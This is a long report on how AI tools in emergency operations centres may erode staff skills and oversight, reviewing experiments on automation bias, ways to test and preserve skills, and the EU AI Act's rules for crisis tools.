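AI also keeps improving. Margondai and colleagues cite one measure showing that the length of the tasks it can complete, mostly in software, has doubled about every seven months since 2019. A skill that seems essential when a recruit starts training may no longer be needed by the time he masters it.

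One argument against insisting on human judgement is that it may lead to more deaths. In one trial, doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments also found that where the AI was better than the people, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by about half a standard deviation. Most of those experiments used simple systems that predate today's language models, and their results varied widely, so the size of the effect may be different for newer systems. But as AI improves, human corrections will probably do harm on more tasks.

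### How far the case holds

Calculators are a poor guide to the effects of chatbots because they are almost never wrong and pupils who use them are still taught mathematics. Margondai and colleagues suggest that language models may also differ because they take over composing an argument or a plan, whereas earlier tools took over storage and calculation. They call this a hypothesis with limited support so far. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor accepts that past automation eventually created new kinds of expertise, but warns that current economic and political conditions may prevent that from happening again.

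The result for older adults may mean that people with sharper minds use more technology. It also concerns general mental health, so it is weak evidence about whether someone can still estimate a river's peak. Particular skills may suffer more. In a study that Margondai and colleagues cite, people who habitually navigated by GPS had worse spatial memory, which also declined faster over three years. Most drivers would probably accept that in exchange for never getting lost, but a fire crew might not, because its navigation system could fail.

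Progress in AI is a better argument for dropping some skills than others. The seven-month figure is based on tasks that AI completes successfully half the time, and the tasks it completes 80% of the time are about four times shorter. Progress has also been clearest on tasks with answers that people can check, such as predicting a river's peak. Deciding whether to wake residents at three in the morning is not that kind of task. It makes sense to keep skills that are slow to relearn until the tool has proved itself, because an authority that drops a skill too early may need years to rebuild it, while keeping it too long wastes some training time.

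The most important objection to letting a skill go is that people who cannot do a task may be unable to judge a tool's answer. According to research cited by Academia Europaea, a person who approves an AI's recommendations has real control only if able to understand and question them. If so, an authority that lets a skill go may also lose the human check it relied on to catch the tool's mistakes.

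### Can people oversee work they cannot do?

People can often check a result without being able to produce it themselves. A resident can see that a flood barrier leaks without knowing how to build one. A call-taker can check a transcribed address by asking the caller to repeat it, and a duty officer can check a damage map by having someone photograph a few houses. These checks work because they are much easier than the task and give a clear answer.

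Some experiments support this. In one that Margondai and colleagues cite, AI models argued for competing answers in front of judges who lacked information the models had. The debate raised the judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, but in other settings the gains were smaller or absent. Debate may help more when judges lack facts than when they lack expertise.

Other evidence suggests that skill at a task does help people oversee it. In the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, people added most when they were better than the AI at the task. In those cases, people working with the AI outperformed people working alone by nearly half a standard deviation. This compares different experiments, so something other than skill could explain the result. The mammogram experiment tested the effect of skill more directly. Wrong advice misled the most experienced radiologists less than the others, though it still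 misled them.

Skill is not enough if people stop paying attention. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which recruiters given a high-quality AI assessed job applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately flawed one. They also cite a review of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms, which concluded that people are largely unable to provide this oversight.

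None of these experiments followed people as they lost a skill to see whether their oversight got worse too. Someone might become slow at drafting plans but stay good at finding mistakes in them. Margondai and colleagues treat checking as a separate skill that could fade without practice. If they are right, regular practice at finding errors might preserve oversight even if staff rarely write a plan from scratch.

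Checking a tool's output is hardest when the tool has left something out. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which a military AI system selects the options a commander sees, so the commander never considers the others. If a tool offers the duty officer three evacuation routes but does not mention that residents of the taller buildings could move upstairs, she may be able to compare the routes without much planning skill. But to notice the missing option, she has to think of it herself, and thinking of options is a large part of planning. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it gives good reason to think that overseeing a plan depends on being able to make one.

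### Moral deskilling

Who gets the first boat is partly a moral question, and some philosophers think people can lose the ability to answer such questions well. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues through practice. Someone becomes honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first following an honest person's example, and gradually learns whom to tell, when and how. Without this practical skill, even a person who sincerely wants to do right will often fail.

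Vallor worries that automated weapons could deprive soldiers of the chance to practise using force ethically, even if a person supervises the weapon and can intervene. But Vallor does not claim that such deskilling is inevitable. Whether a technology causes it is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how people use the technology. Computers seem to have raised skills about as often as they have lowered them.

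In *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, Green extends the concern to AI that makes decisions for people more generally. In crisis management, the obvious examples are deciding which patients to treat first (triage), ordering an evacuation, and rationing boats or hospital beds.

The academies warn of moral deskilling and also advise against referring such choices to an AI tool at all. One reason is that the values involved are hard to formalise, though better models may make this less of an obstacle. Another is that AI's mandate to make these choices is doubtful, and better models would not change that. The academies also want authorities to agree before a crisis on the principles for setting priorities. Arguing about those principles is a kind of moral practice. If the town's doctors, fire chief and councillors decide in spring who should get the boats first,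 they will probably do it better than one tired officer could at night.

The spring meeting may matter more than any one officer's character. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) criticises Vallor's account and argues that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing moral traits. This could happen in the river town if the planning software came with default priorities and nobody saw any need for the meeting.

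Delegating technical work might also strengthen practical judgement. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that each person has a limited supply of judgement, which fatigue, stress and overload can use up. They imagine a commander who can handle the threats she faces now but could not handle another. She might let an automated system intercept incoming missiles so that she can think clearly about everything else. Similarly, an incident commander who has spent all night reconciling lists of crews may be in no state to decide at dawn whether to abandon the flood wall. (Software is not the only remedy. Wood and Rebera note that "a nap is sometimes the operationally sound decision".)

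Wood and Rebera's argument gives only limited support to everyday delegation. They say that experienced commanders use up less judgement on a decision than novices do, so an officer who delegates even on quiet days may never get the experience that would make hard decisions easier. They also think people should use systems whose workings they cannot see only when they would otherwise run short of judgement, and should first look for simpler software or help from colleagues. An officer could follow Vallor as well as Wood and Rebera by delegating when she is overloaded and doing the work herself when she is not. Nobody has measured whether delegation weakens or strengthens the moral or practical judgement of crisis staff.

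### Four tests for keeping a skill

An authority that is deciding whether to let a skill go can ask four questions:

- How often does the tool fail in the conditions where staff will rely on it?
- What does a failure cost?
- How long would staff need to relearn the skill?
- Does overseeing the tool depend on having the skill?

The last question deserves the most weight, because staff who can't do the task themselves may miss an error that looks plausible. The table applies the tests to five tasks, but its entries are rough judgements because researchers have measured few of these things in crisis work.

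| Task | Tool failures | Cost of a failure | Time to relearn | Does oversight need the skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Probably more common on noisy calls | Usually low if the call-taker is also listening | Hours or days | No |
| Damage mapping | More common in unfamiliar places | Moderate, as crews on the ground can correct the map | Probably months | Partly |
| Resource allocation | Probably rare in routine work, more common in unusual incidents | High when resources are short | Months or longer | Yes, in unusual incidents |
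| Evacuation timing | Unknown, probably most common in record events | Very high | Possibly years | Yes |
| Triage priorities | Common | Very high | Months or years | Yes |

Transcription is the easiest skill to give up. Dispatchers managed with pen and paper during the CrowdStrike outage, and anyone who heard the call can correct the transcript. Call-takers still need to listen well and ask good questions.

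Most towns have no damage-mapping skills to lose. But AI mapping tools can become less accurate when the images differ from those they were trained on, and Academia Europaea points to stark differences between tools that map buildings in Cairo, Lagos and Kinshasa. AI is now so common in satellite image processing that there may be no processing done without it for comparison, which makes its failure rate hard to establish. A region should therefore keep a few people who can interpret the images themselves, and each town needs someone who knows which streets to check on foot.

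Resource allocation includes two tasks, routine scheduling and sharing out scarce resources in an emergency. An ambulance service can safely let software schedule routine patient journeys, as long as staff can still arrange urgent ones by hand. Planners should keep the skill of sharing out six boats in a flood, because those decisions may depend on things that are in no database, such as which neighbouring fire chief will lend a seventh.

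The case for keeping a human skill is strongest for deciding when to evacuate. Officers rarely get to practise it, and the academies warn that AI models can be overconfident when conditions differ from their training data. Officers need to know enough to doubt a tool's forecast of a river's peak, even if they can't make a better one, and to weigh the danger of waiting against the harm of an unnecessary evacuation.

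In triage, judging who is sickest is a separate task from deciding who should go first. A tool may be better than staff at the first task, as the software in the Swedish dispatch trial appeared to be. Refusing to use such a tool just to keep staff in practice could lead to deaths, so a centre should use it and also maintain its staff's clinical skills so they can catch the tool's errors. Deciding who should go first when help cannot reach everyone in time is a moral choice, and the people who make it must be able to defend it to the public.

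A town with one emergency manager can't keep all these skills itself. The region can employ the image specialists, and a neighbouring authority might help plan how to use boats. But the town's own duty officer needs to be able to decide when to evacuate, because she may have no time to reach anyone else.

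## How can an operations centre detect skill loss and prevent it?

Once an authority has decided which skills to keep, it needs to test whether its staff still have them. Watching them at work will reveal little, because they work with the tool, and their own assessments may be unreliable. Tsim and colleagues cite a study in which 157 first-year medical students examined virtual patients, and at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. In another study they cite, teams of students made the right diagnosis between 23% and 74% of the time, while their confidence ranged from 71% to 86%. Experienced duty officers may judge themselves more accurately than students do, but the centre would have to test them to find out.

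### Testing people without the tool

An operations centre should first test its officers before it introduces the AI tool, since nobody can reconstruct a baseline afterwards. Each officer gets a flood scenario with a map, a list of boats and a stream of reports, and has to write a plan and decide when to evacuate. Each officer then repeats the test with a new scenario every few months.

The new scenario has to be about as hard as the old one. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) built the test in their trauma care study, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, from real cases. They began with 28 that a statistical model rated as borderline and dropped four because two doctors disagreed about whether the patient had needed blood. From the rest they chose 12, half with patients who had needed the treatment and half with patients who hadn't. A centre could use old incident logs in the same way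 and drop any scenario on which experienced officers disagree. It should also give half its officers scenario A first and the other half scenario B, so that an unexpectedly hard scenario isn't mistaken for a loss of skill.

Two people from another authority should score the plans without knowing who wrote them or whether they were written before or after the tool was introduced. Otherwise, a manager who bought the tool, or opposed buying it, may score the plans to fit his expectations. The assessors need a list of specific points, such as whether the planner checked that the road to the shelter would stay dry, because overall impressions vary too much.

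The timing of skill tests also matters. Liu and colleagues took their chatbot away without warning, which is closer to a real outage than a test people have prepared for. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* argues for testing people some time after they last had help. It describes a study in which people did better while they had AI, but their accuracy on new items just after using it declined over the weeks.

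The centre should run a separate test with the tool on and a deliberate error in its advice. A test without the tool would miss an officer who plans well alone but follows the tool when it is wrong.

### Why simple before-and-after rates fail

Comparing how often officers made the right decision in the year before the tool and the year after may not show whether the tool eroded their skills, because other things may have changed too. The Polish colonoscopy researchers compared rates in this way, and their critics could point to changes in the patients and the workload. In an operations centre, a wet winter or two resignations could also change the figures.

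Even without such changes, the centre would have far too few cases. *Statistical primer* sets out a standard formula for the number of cases needed in each period:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For the Polish fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, n is about 825. A centre that ran forty drills a year would need about twenty years of drills before buying the tool and another twenty afterwards.

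Graded scores need fewer cases because they contain more information. If assessors only mark decisions right or wrong, an officer who orders the evacuation five minutes late gets the same mark as one who never orders it. The formula for graded scores is n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², where d is the fall in score, measured in standard deviations.

Testing the same officers twice further reduces the number needed, because comparing each officer with her own earlier score removes most of the variation between officers. The number is multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between first and second scores. *Sensei*, a paper on counting cells, makes the same point about samples taken from one patient before and after treatment. The table assumes a correlation of 0.7, which is a guess. It also assumes that a right-or-wrong result reflects an underlying score with a normal distribution, which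 makes the Polish fall equivalent to about 0.19 standard deviations.

| Method | Needed to detect the Polish fall | Needed to detect a fall of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, different cases | 825 cases per period | 130 cases per period |
| Graded scores, different people | 445 people per period | 63 people per period |
| Graded scores, same people twice | 135 people | About 20 people |

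Six duty officers are still too few for any of these. Under the same assumptions, and allowing for the small group, a centre could reliably detect an average fall only if it were at least about 1.1 standard deviations, enough to take a typical officer down to around the 14th percentile of the original scores. Three or four neighbouring centres using the same scenarios could together detect a fall half that size. If one of them had not yet bought the tool, they could also check whether its officers were declining just as fast.

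A single centre can test whether each officer is able to write a safe plan in the time available, without having to prove that skill has fallen. An officer who can't do so needs practice, whether the cause is the tool, the rota or eight years without a major incident. A minimum standard also works for recruits who joined after the tool was introduced and have no earlier score.

### Making people think before they accept advice

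One simple safeguard is for people to form a view before they see the tool's output. Suppose the duty officer has to write down a rough estimate of the river's peak before the forecast appears. If she writes "about 4.8" and the tool predicts 4.1, she has a reason to phone someone upstream.

Psychologists call measures like this cognitive forcing functions, steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make people think it through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 Americans recruited online. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

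The table shows how people did at picking out the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

| Condition | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| AI with an explanation | 8% | 64% |
| AI with a forcing step | 27% | 48% |

The forcing steps closed nearly half of the gap between people with the AI and people without it. Nearly half of the participants' answers still repeated the AI's mistake, and no forcing step was clearly better than the others. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, people with a forcing step did about as well (57%) as people without one (56%), presumably because they rejected more of the bad advice but also a little more of the good advice. Mastrianni and colleagues cite other studies in which people who decided first accepted less advice, whether it was right or wrong.

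People tended to like least the designs that made them most accurate when the AI was wrong. With the forcing steps, people who enjoy hard thinking and those who don't improved by a similar amount at spotting the AI's mistake about the main ingredient. Those who enjoy hard thinking gained clearly more only when they also had to find the best replacement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and worsen their performance, so a centre should probably reserve forcing steps for its few most consequential decisions.

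Making an estimate before seeing the AI's advice takes time, which is a drawback in an emergency. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure responded faster when the AI's advice came first, with similar accuracy. An officer who has forty minutes can spare one for her own estimate, but a call-taker with a caller on the line may not be able to.

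Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation may not preserve skill, even though the person still does the work. The only direct evidence here concerns learning a skill rather than keeping one. In an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, cited by Mastrianni and colleagues, people who made a nutrition decision and then saw the AI's recommendation learned nothing measurable. Those who saw only the AI's explanation and had to draw the conclusion themselves did learn. The participants were beginners, so an experienced officer might still keep her skill by deciding first, but a recruit may need to see the reasons without the answer.

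### Do explanations help?

Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice from an AI, and another in which explanations made them more likely to accept it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that explanations may fail because people take their mere presence as a sign that the AI is competent, without weighing what they say. Explanations may work better when a task is hard or a lot depends on it, because people then have more reason to read them.

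The kind of explanation probably matters as well. If the system forecasts that the river will peak at 4.1 metres, a paragraph of fluent reasoning gives the duty officer little to check. She can find the fault more easily if the explanation shows that the forecast depends heavily on one upstream gauge, which has barely moved during two hours of heavy rain.

### Trauma doctors against the clock

The main experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues is the best test of these ideas in conditions like an emergency. They recruited 35 clinicians, nearly all doctors, from six American hospital systems. Each clinician listened to 12 timed simulations of cases involving injured children. Each report lasted about 90 seconds, and the clinician then had another 30 seconds to finish deciding whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

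The clinicians had no AI in three cases. In another three, a simulated AI display gathered the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, the same display also recommended for or against each treatment once the report had finished. Three of the 12 recommendations each clinician received were deliberately wrong.

| Comparison, over 816 decisions | Odds of a correct decision | Margin of error |
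|---|---|---|
| Information against no AI | 1.26 times as high | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations against no AI | 1.80 times as high | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations against information alone | 1.44 times as high | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the second difference is statistically significant. The clinicians did better, and took no longer, with information and recommendations than with no AI, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. Chance could explain the other difference, so the experiment doesn't show that adding recommendations is better than giving information alone.

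The wrong recommendations did little harm. Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and switched to a wrong answer afterwards in only two. In another six, they had not yet answered when they saw it, and then chose wrongly. Most of the clinicians had decided while the report was still running, so the recommendation served as a late check on their decision. One emergency doctor said a conflicting recommendation was useful even when the AI was wrong, because it "forces me to stop and think".

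Some of the apparent benefit of recommendations may be due to chance or to easier cases. Many clinicians settled on an answer before any recommendation appeared. Those answers were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in the cases with information alone, even though the displays were the same up to that point. The 64% excludes clinicians who later corrected a mistake, which explains part of the difference, but there were too few of them to explain all of it.

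The finding about the order of events may be the most useful one for an operations centre. A planning tool could show reports as they arrive and hold back its recommendation until the officer has had time to form a view. It should also show what information is missing. A summary can mislead by leaving something out, yet the clinicians raised few concerns about the AI's summaries and tended to regard them as objective. A duty officer who sees "no report yet from the east bank" is less likely to assume that the east bank is dry.

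The clinicians used an unfamiliar system for a single session, and nobody tested whether their unaided judgement changed. A junior surgeon reported feeling more like someone "learning from the AI" and said they might be afraid to go against it in a real case. Newer duty officers may need explicit permission to overrule a tool.

### Practising with a tool that fails

Warning people that a tool can fail has little effect if they have never seen it happen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

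The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only had the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to notice), apparently because the warning-only group had learned from the first miss.

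The training didn't help students catch a different kind of failure, a false diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end, 74% of all the students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. An earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe had the reverse result. Students who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but were no more alert to missed alarms.

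Only 23 students completed the experiment properly, so the percentages are rough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Bahner's results are compatible with that if "prevented" means eliminated, because experiencing a failure made one kind of error much rarer, at least on the same day. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found, in *Misuse of automation*, that a failure affects people's later behaviour more than a period of trouble-free use does.

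Training should therefore include every kind of failure the centre cares about. In one exercise the flood tool might fail to flag a flooded street, in another it might predict too low a peak, and in a third it might crash. This training takes time. Bahner's students spent four hours learning to find faults by hand before they used the aid. Too many planted failures could teach staff to distrust a tool that is usually right, so trainers should tell them how often it really fails.

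### Handing the task back for a while

Operators can also take a task back from the automation at intervals. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants flew a simulator for three half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while automation handled the engines, and they were supposed to notice when the automation failed. They noticed few failures during the first 40 minutes.

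Some participants then ran the engine task themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again. Over the remaining 40 minutes, they noticed significantly more failures than participants whose task had stayed automated throughout. Handing the task back only to those who had been monitoring badly also improved detection.

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists this experiment among studies showing that flexible automation has several benefits, including maintaining skills. But Parasuraman and colleagues tested people for less than an hour and measured how well they monitored the automation, not whether they kept a skill. Ten minutes of manual work may have refreshed people's attention or reminded them how the engines behaved.

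In an operations centre, the officer could work out the next hour's boat assignments herself once or twice a shift. This would also help her keep track of where the boats are, which she would need to know if the tool crashed. The danger is the extra workload, so the tool should hand work back during quiet periods, though a flood may not have many.

Skill loss also depends on how much of the work the tool does. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared aids that automated different amounts of the work. People had trouble returning to manual work after using the most highly automated one. A centre could set its tool to gather reports and compare options but leave the planner to write the plan, though the tool would then save less time.

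### Using the tool less, or differently

Some safeguards try to change how people use a tool without limiting what it can do. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave British adults fraction problems and a chatbot that offered guidance by default but supplied the full answer on request. After each problem, some participants got a short note on how they had used the chatbot and what that meant for their practice. Others earned ten points for a correct answer they had reached alone or with guidance, but only one if they had asked for the full answer. Everyone then took a test without the chatbot. The analysis covered 704 people.

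| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 65% |
| Chatbot only | 18% | 62% |
| Chatbot with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Chatbot with points | 15% | 58% |
| Chatbot with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer, after allowing for differences between people and problems. It also raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by about 50%, but the evidence for this is weak. The margin of error runs from a 2% fall to a 133% rise, and the result is statistically significant only because Maier and colleagues had predicted its direction in advance. The test also came straight after the practice.

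Points made people use the chatbot less but didn't clearly reduce requests for full answers or improve their scores. People may have given up useful hints along with the answers. This is a reason not to reward staff simply for using a tool less.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested something similar with logic puzzles. When AI help cost less, participants asked for it more often, and those who asked for it did worse once it was removed. Weaker participants may have asked more often, so the help itself may not have caused the difference. Still, a tool that offers a full draft at one click encourages people to take it. A planning tool could instead start with questions or a checklist, like the guided tutor in the Turkish schools, and write a full draft only when the planner asks for one.

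A centre could easily provide feedback. A monthly note might show a planner that the tool had written nine of his last ten plans and that he had changed one road in them. Staff might resent a tool that reports on them, so the note should go to the planner and not to his manager.

Regular practice without automation is the most direct way to keep a skill. Research on skill decay and on pilots supports it more strongly than any other measure here, although none of that research tested an AI planning tool. Staff can practise on the job if the case is minor and there is time to correct a mistake. For example, a planner could plan a small road closure by hand while a colleague watches the tool's version and steps in if the planner has missed something dangerous. This needs two people, and it gives little practice at handling serious floods, when the town most needs the skill.

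### Simulated callers

Exercises can supply the serious cases, but they are expensive to run. AI has begun to reduce that cost in call-taking. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Real-World Design and Deployment*, describe a training system they built with the emergency communications department in Nashville. Preparing one new call-taker takes up to 720 hours of one-to-one instruction, and many American centres don't have enough experienced staff to provide it.

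The trainee picks up an ordinary work phone and an AI plays the caller, who might be elderly, panicking or not a native English speaker. Software checks the call against 1,651 precise requirements that the team drew from the department's written procedures, such as asking for the address in the first three turns. Over six months, 190 people completed 1,120 sessions, or about six each.

Chen and Ma found that a language model could not score calls reliably by itself. They had it answer only narrow questions, such as whether the trainee had asked for an address, and combined the answers using formal logic. On 1,244 real calls, this method agreed with expert assessors about 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the best language model working alone. Human reviewers still checked the results, which was useful for identifying mistakes by both the system and the trainees. In 28% of the errors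 that trainees blamed on the system, the recordings showed that the trainee had made the mistake. One trainee complained of getting no credit for verifying an address, but had asked for it without confirming it.

These figures show that a busy centre can run such training and score it consistently, but not that trainees handle real calls better afterwards. The design is still promising because the AI gives trainees work to do, whereas a live assistant that suggests the next question takes some of that work away.

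An operations centre could have an AI play frightened residents, a hospital that needs transport and a neighbouring fire chief who is reluctant to lend a boat in training exercises. Scoring would be harder because there is no detailed list of requirements for a good evacuation, so the centre would still need people to judge the plans. It would also need to check that the simulated flood behaves like a real one, because officers could otherwise learn skills that don't carry over to real floods.

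### Which effects have lasted?

Most of these experiments tested whether people relied too much on a tool during one session, and far fewer tested whether people kept a skill for months.

| Safeguard | Effect | Longest period measured |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice | People followed fewer wrong suggestions | One 15-minute session |
| Training with failures | People missed fewer faults of the kind they had practised | The same day |
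| Handing the task back | People noticed more failures | About 40 minutes |
| Feedback on tool use | People asked for fewer full answers and did slightly better unaided | One session |
| Weekly scores against the computer | Weather forecasters improved on its guidance by more | One winter |
| Regular unaided practice | Pilots flew more accurately, and skills faded more slowly | Months |

Nobody randomly assigned the forecasters or pilots to these measures, and there seems to be no experiment in which users of an AI decision aid were randomly assigned to practise regularly without it and then tested months later. Until there is one, a centre should treat the first four measures as protection against a bad forecast during the current shift and rely on unaided practice to maintain its officers' skills.

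### A year's programme for six officers

The following programme is an illustration with invented dates and hours, and nobody has tested this combination. It assumes the authority from the earlier example, which has six duty officers, handles about twelve incidents a year and plans to switch on its planning tool on 1 April.

| Date | What each officer does | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 11 January | First unaided test | 2 |
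| Week of 8 March | Second unaided test | 2 |
| Last week of March | Training in which the tool misses a flooded street, predicts too low a peak and crashes | 4 |
| April, May, July, August, October and November | A 90-minute planning exercise each month without the tool | 9 |
| Week of 14 June | Third unaided test, then a test with a planted error | 3 |
| Week of 13 September | Fourth unaided test | 2 |
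| Mid-October | Refresher training with new tool failures | 2 |
| Week of 6 December | Fifth unaided test, then a test with a planted error | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** |

Each unaided test consists of two 45-minute scenarios and half an hour of discussion. Officers know the week of a test but not the day. The centre runs two tests before introducing the tool because people often do better the second time just from knowing what to expect. With only one, the centre could mistake that improvement for a benefit of the tool.

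Together, the six officers would spend 162 hours on the programme. Scoring would add 60 hours if two outside assessors each spent half an hour on each of the 60 unaided plans, and writing the scenarios might take another 60 hours. The total of 282 hours is between seven and eight weeks' work for one person. Neighbouring centres could share the scenarios and score one another's plans.

During real incidents, officers would use the tool as normal but, when they had time, write down their own estimate before opening the tool's forecast. The centre would keep these estimates and compare them with what the river did. This would build a small record of unaided judgement from real floods with almost no extra work.

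The centre should decide in January what it will do about bad results. An officer who falls below the minimum standard could get a month of extra practice and a second test, and work with a colleague until she passes. If several officers fall below it, the centre could double the number of unaided exercises or stop the tool from writing full drafts. If officers do well without the tool but accept the planted errors, more planning practice is unlikely to help, and the centre should change how the tool presents its advice.

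Good scores in December would suggest that officers can use the tool and keep their skills with about 27 hours of work a year. They would not prove that the tool is harmless, because the tests and exercises are themselves practice. Those 27 hours are three and a half days, which may be all the training time a small town's only emergency manager has. If she has to cut something, she should keep the monthly exercises and one or two of the unaided tests, and ask a neighbouring authority to score them.

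## What do laws and official guidance require?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires some organisations to put competent people in charge of their AI tools, and it mentions automation bias by name. Whether those duties apply to the river town depends on what its tools are for. The Act does not explicitly require an authority to run a programme like this one.

The Act sorts AI by the risk it poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices and sets the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it, such as a town that buys a flood tool. The Act exempts AI used for military or national security purposes, but the science academies conclude in their review, carried by Academia Europaea, that the Act still covers civil protection unless it clearly operates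 under a national security mandate.

### Which crisis tools are high-risk?

An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(d), reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch first responders or set priorities for dispatching them, or to triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page on its help desk for the Act, gives examples of what it thinks this includes:

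| Tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks calls to 112, the European emergency number, by urgency | Yes |
| An assistant that listens to calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency | Yes |
| Software that recommends how to allocate crews to a wildfire | Yes |
| Software that transcribes unclear calls and picks out keywords | No |
| Software that identifies flood-prone areas or models how a wildfire might spread | No |

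The second row describes a tool much like the cardiac arrest tool that researchers tested in Copenhagen. A tool can be on the list even if a person makes the decision, as with the wildfire software in the third row, which only supports staff. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* says call centres will have to review some of their practices.

On this reading, software that recommends where to send the town's six boats would probably be high-risk, and the tool that forecasts the river's peak probably would not. Evacuation advice is harder to classify, because an officer can order residents to leave without dispatching anyone. The academies' review also finds that early-warning, situational-awareness and risk-prediction tools mostly fall outside the annex unless they directly affect the dispatch of emergency services. So the strictest rules may not cover the tools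 that inform evacuation decisions, where the case for keeping human skill is strongest. The review's conclusion that the high-risk category ensures the necessary safeguards for crisis management systems is too optimistic.

An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk either, unless someone builds it into a high-risk product. A company that puts a language model into dispatch software has to meet the high-risk rules. Those rules probably don't cover a planner who asks the same model to draft a shift plan.

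Some tools within a listed area can also be exempt from the rules because they do only a narrow or preparatory task. The Commission's examples come from welfare offices. It treats software that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision as exempt, partly because the official must review the relevant information before deciding. If the same reasoning applied to a summary of field reports, the exemption would depend partly on the duty officer checking the reports herself. She may not do so, since the trauma doctors in the experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues tended to regard such summaries as objective.

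The Commission's examples accompany its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) forecast a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, including emergency calls and dispatch. According to the National Law Review, this amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The stated reasons for the postponement include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

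If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without extra obligations as long as the design stays the same. A dispatch centre could therefore buy a tool in 2028 that has never gone through the new checks. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities, and a significant change to the design makes the full rules apply sooner.

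The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies. It covers every organisation that uses AI, whatever its size and however low the risk, including a one-person emergency office with a chatbot. But the amendment weakened it. Organisations originally had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union said it made the change because the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

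Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states in *AI literacy* that the Act prescribes no standard training or certificate. It recommends refresher courses and good records, and warns that a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if someone is harmed.

AI literacy also has little to do with most of the skills at risk. The Act defines it as the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks. A duty officer could understand how flood models fail and still be unable to estimate a peak from the radar. Her authority could meet the duty with a course on language models and give her no practice at planning.

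### Competent for how long?

Two further articles address the problem more directly, though neither applies to crisis tools until December 2027. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

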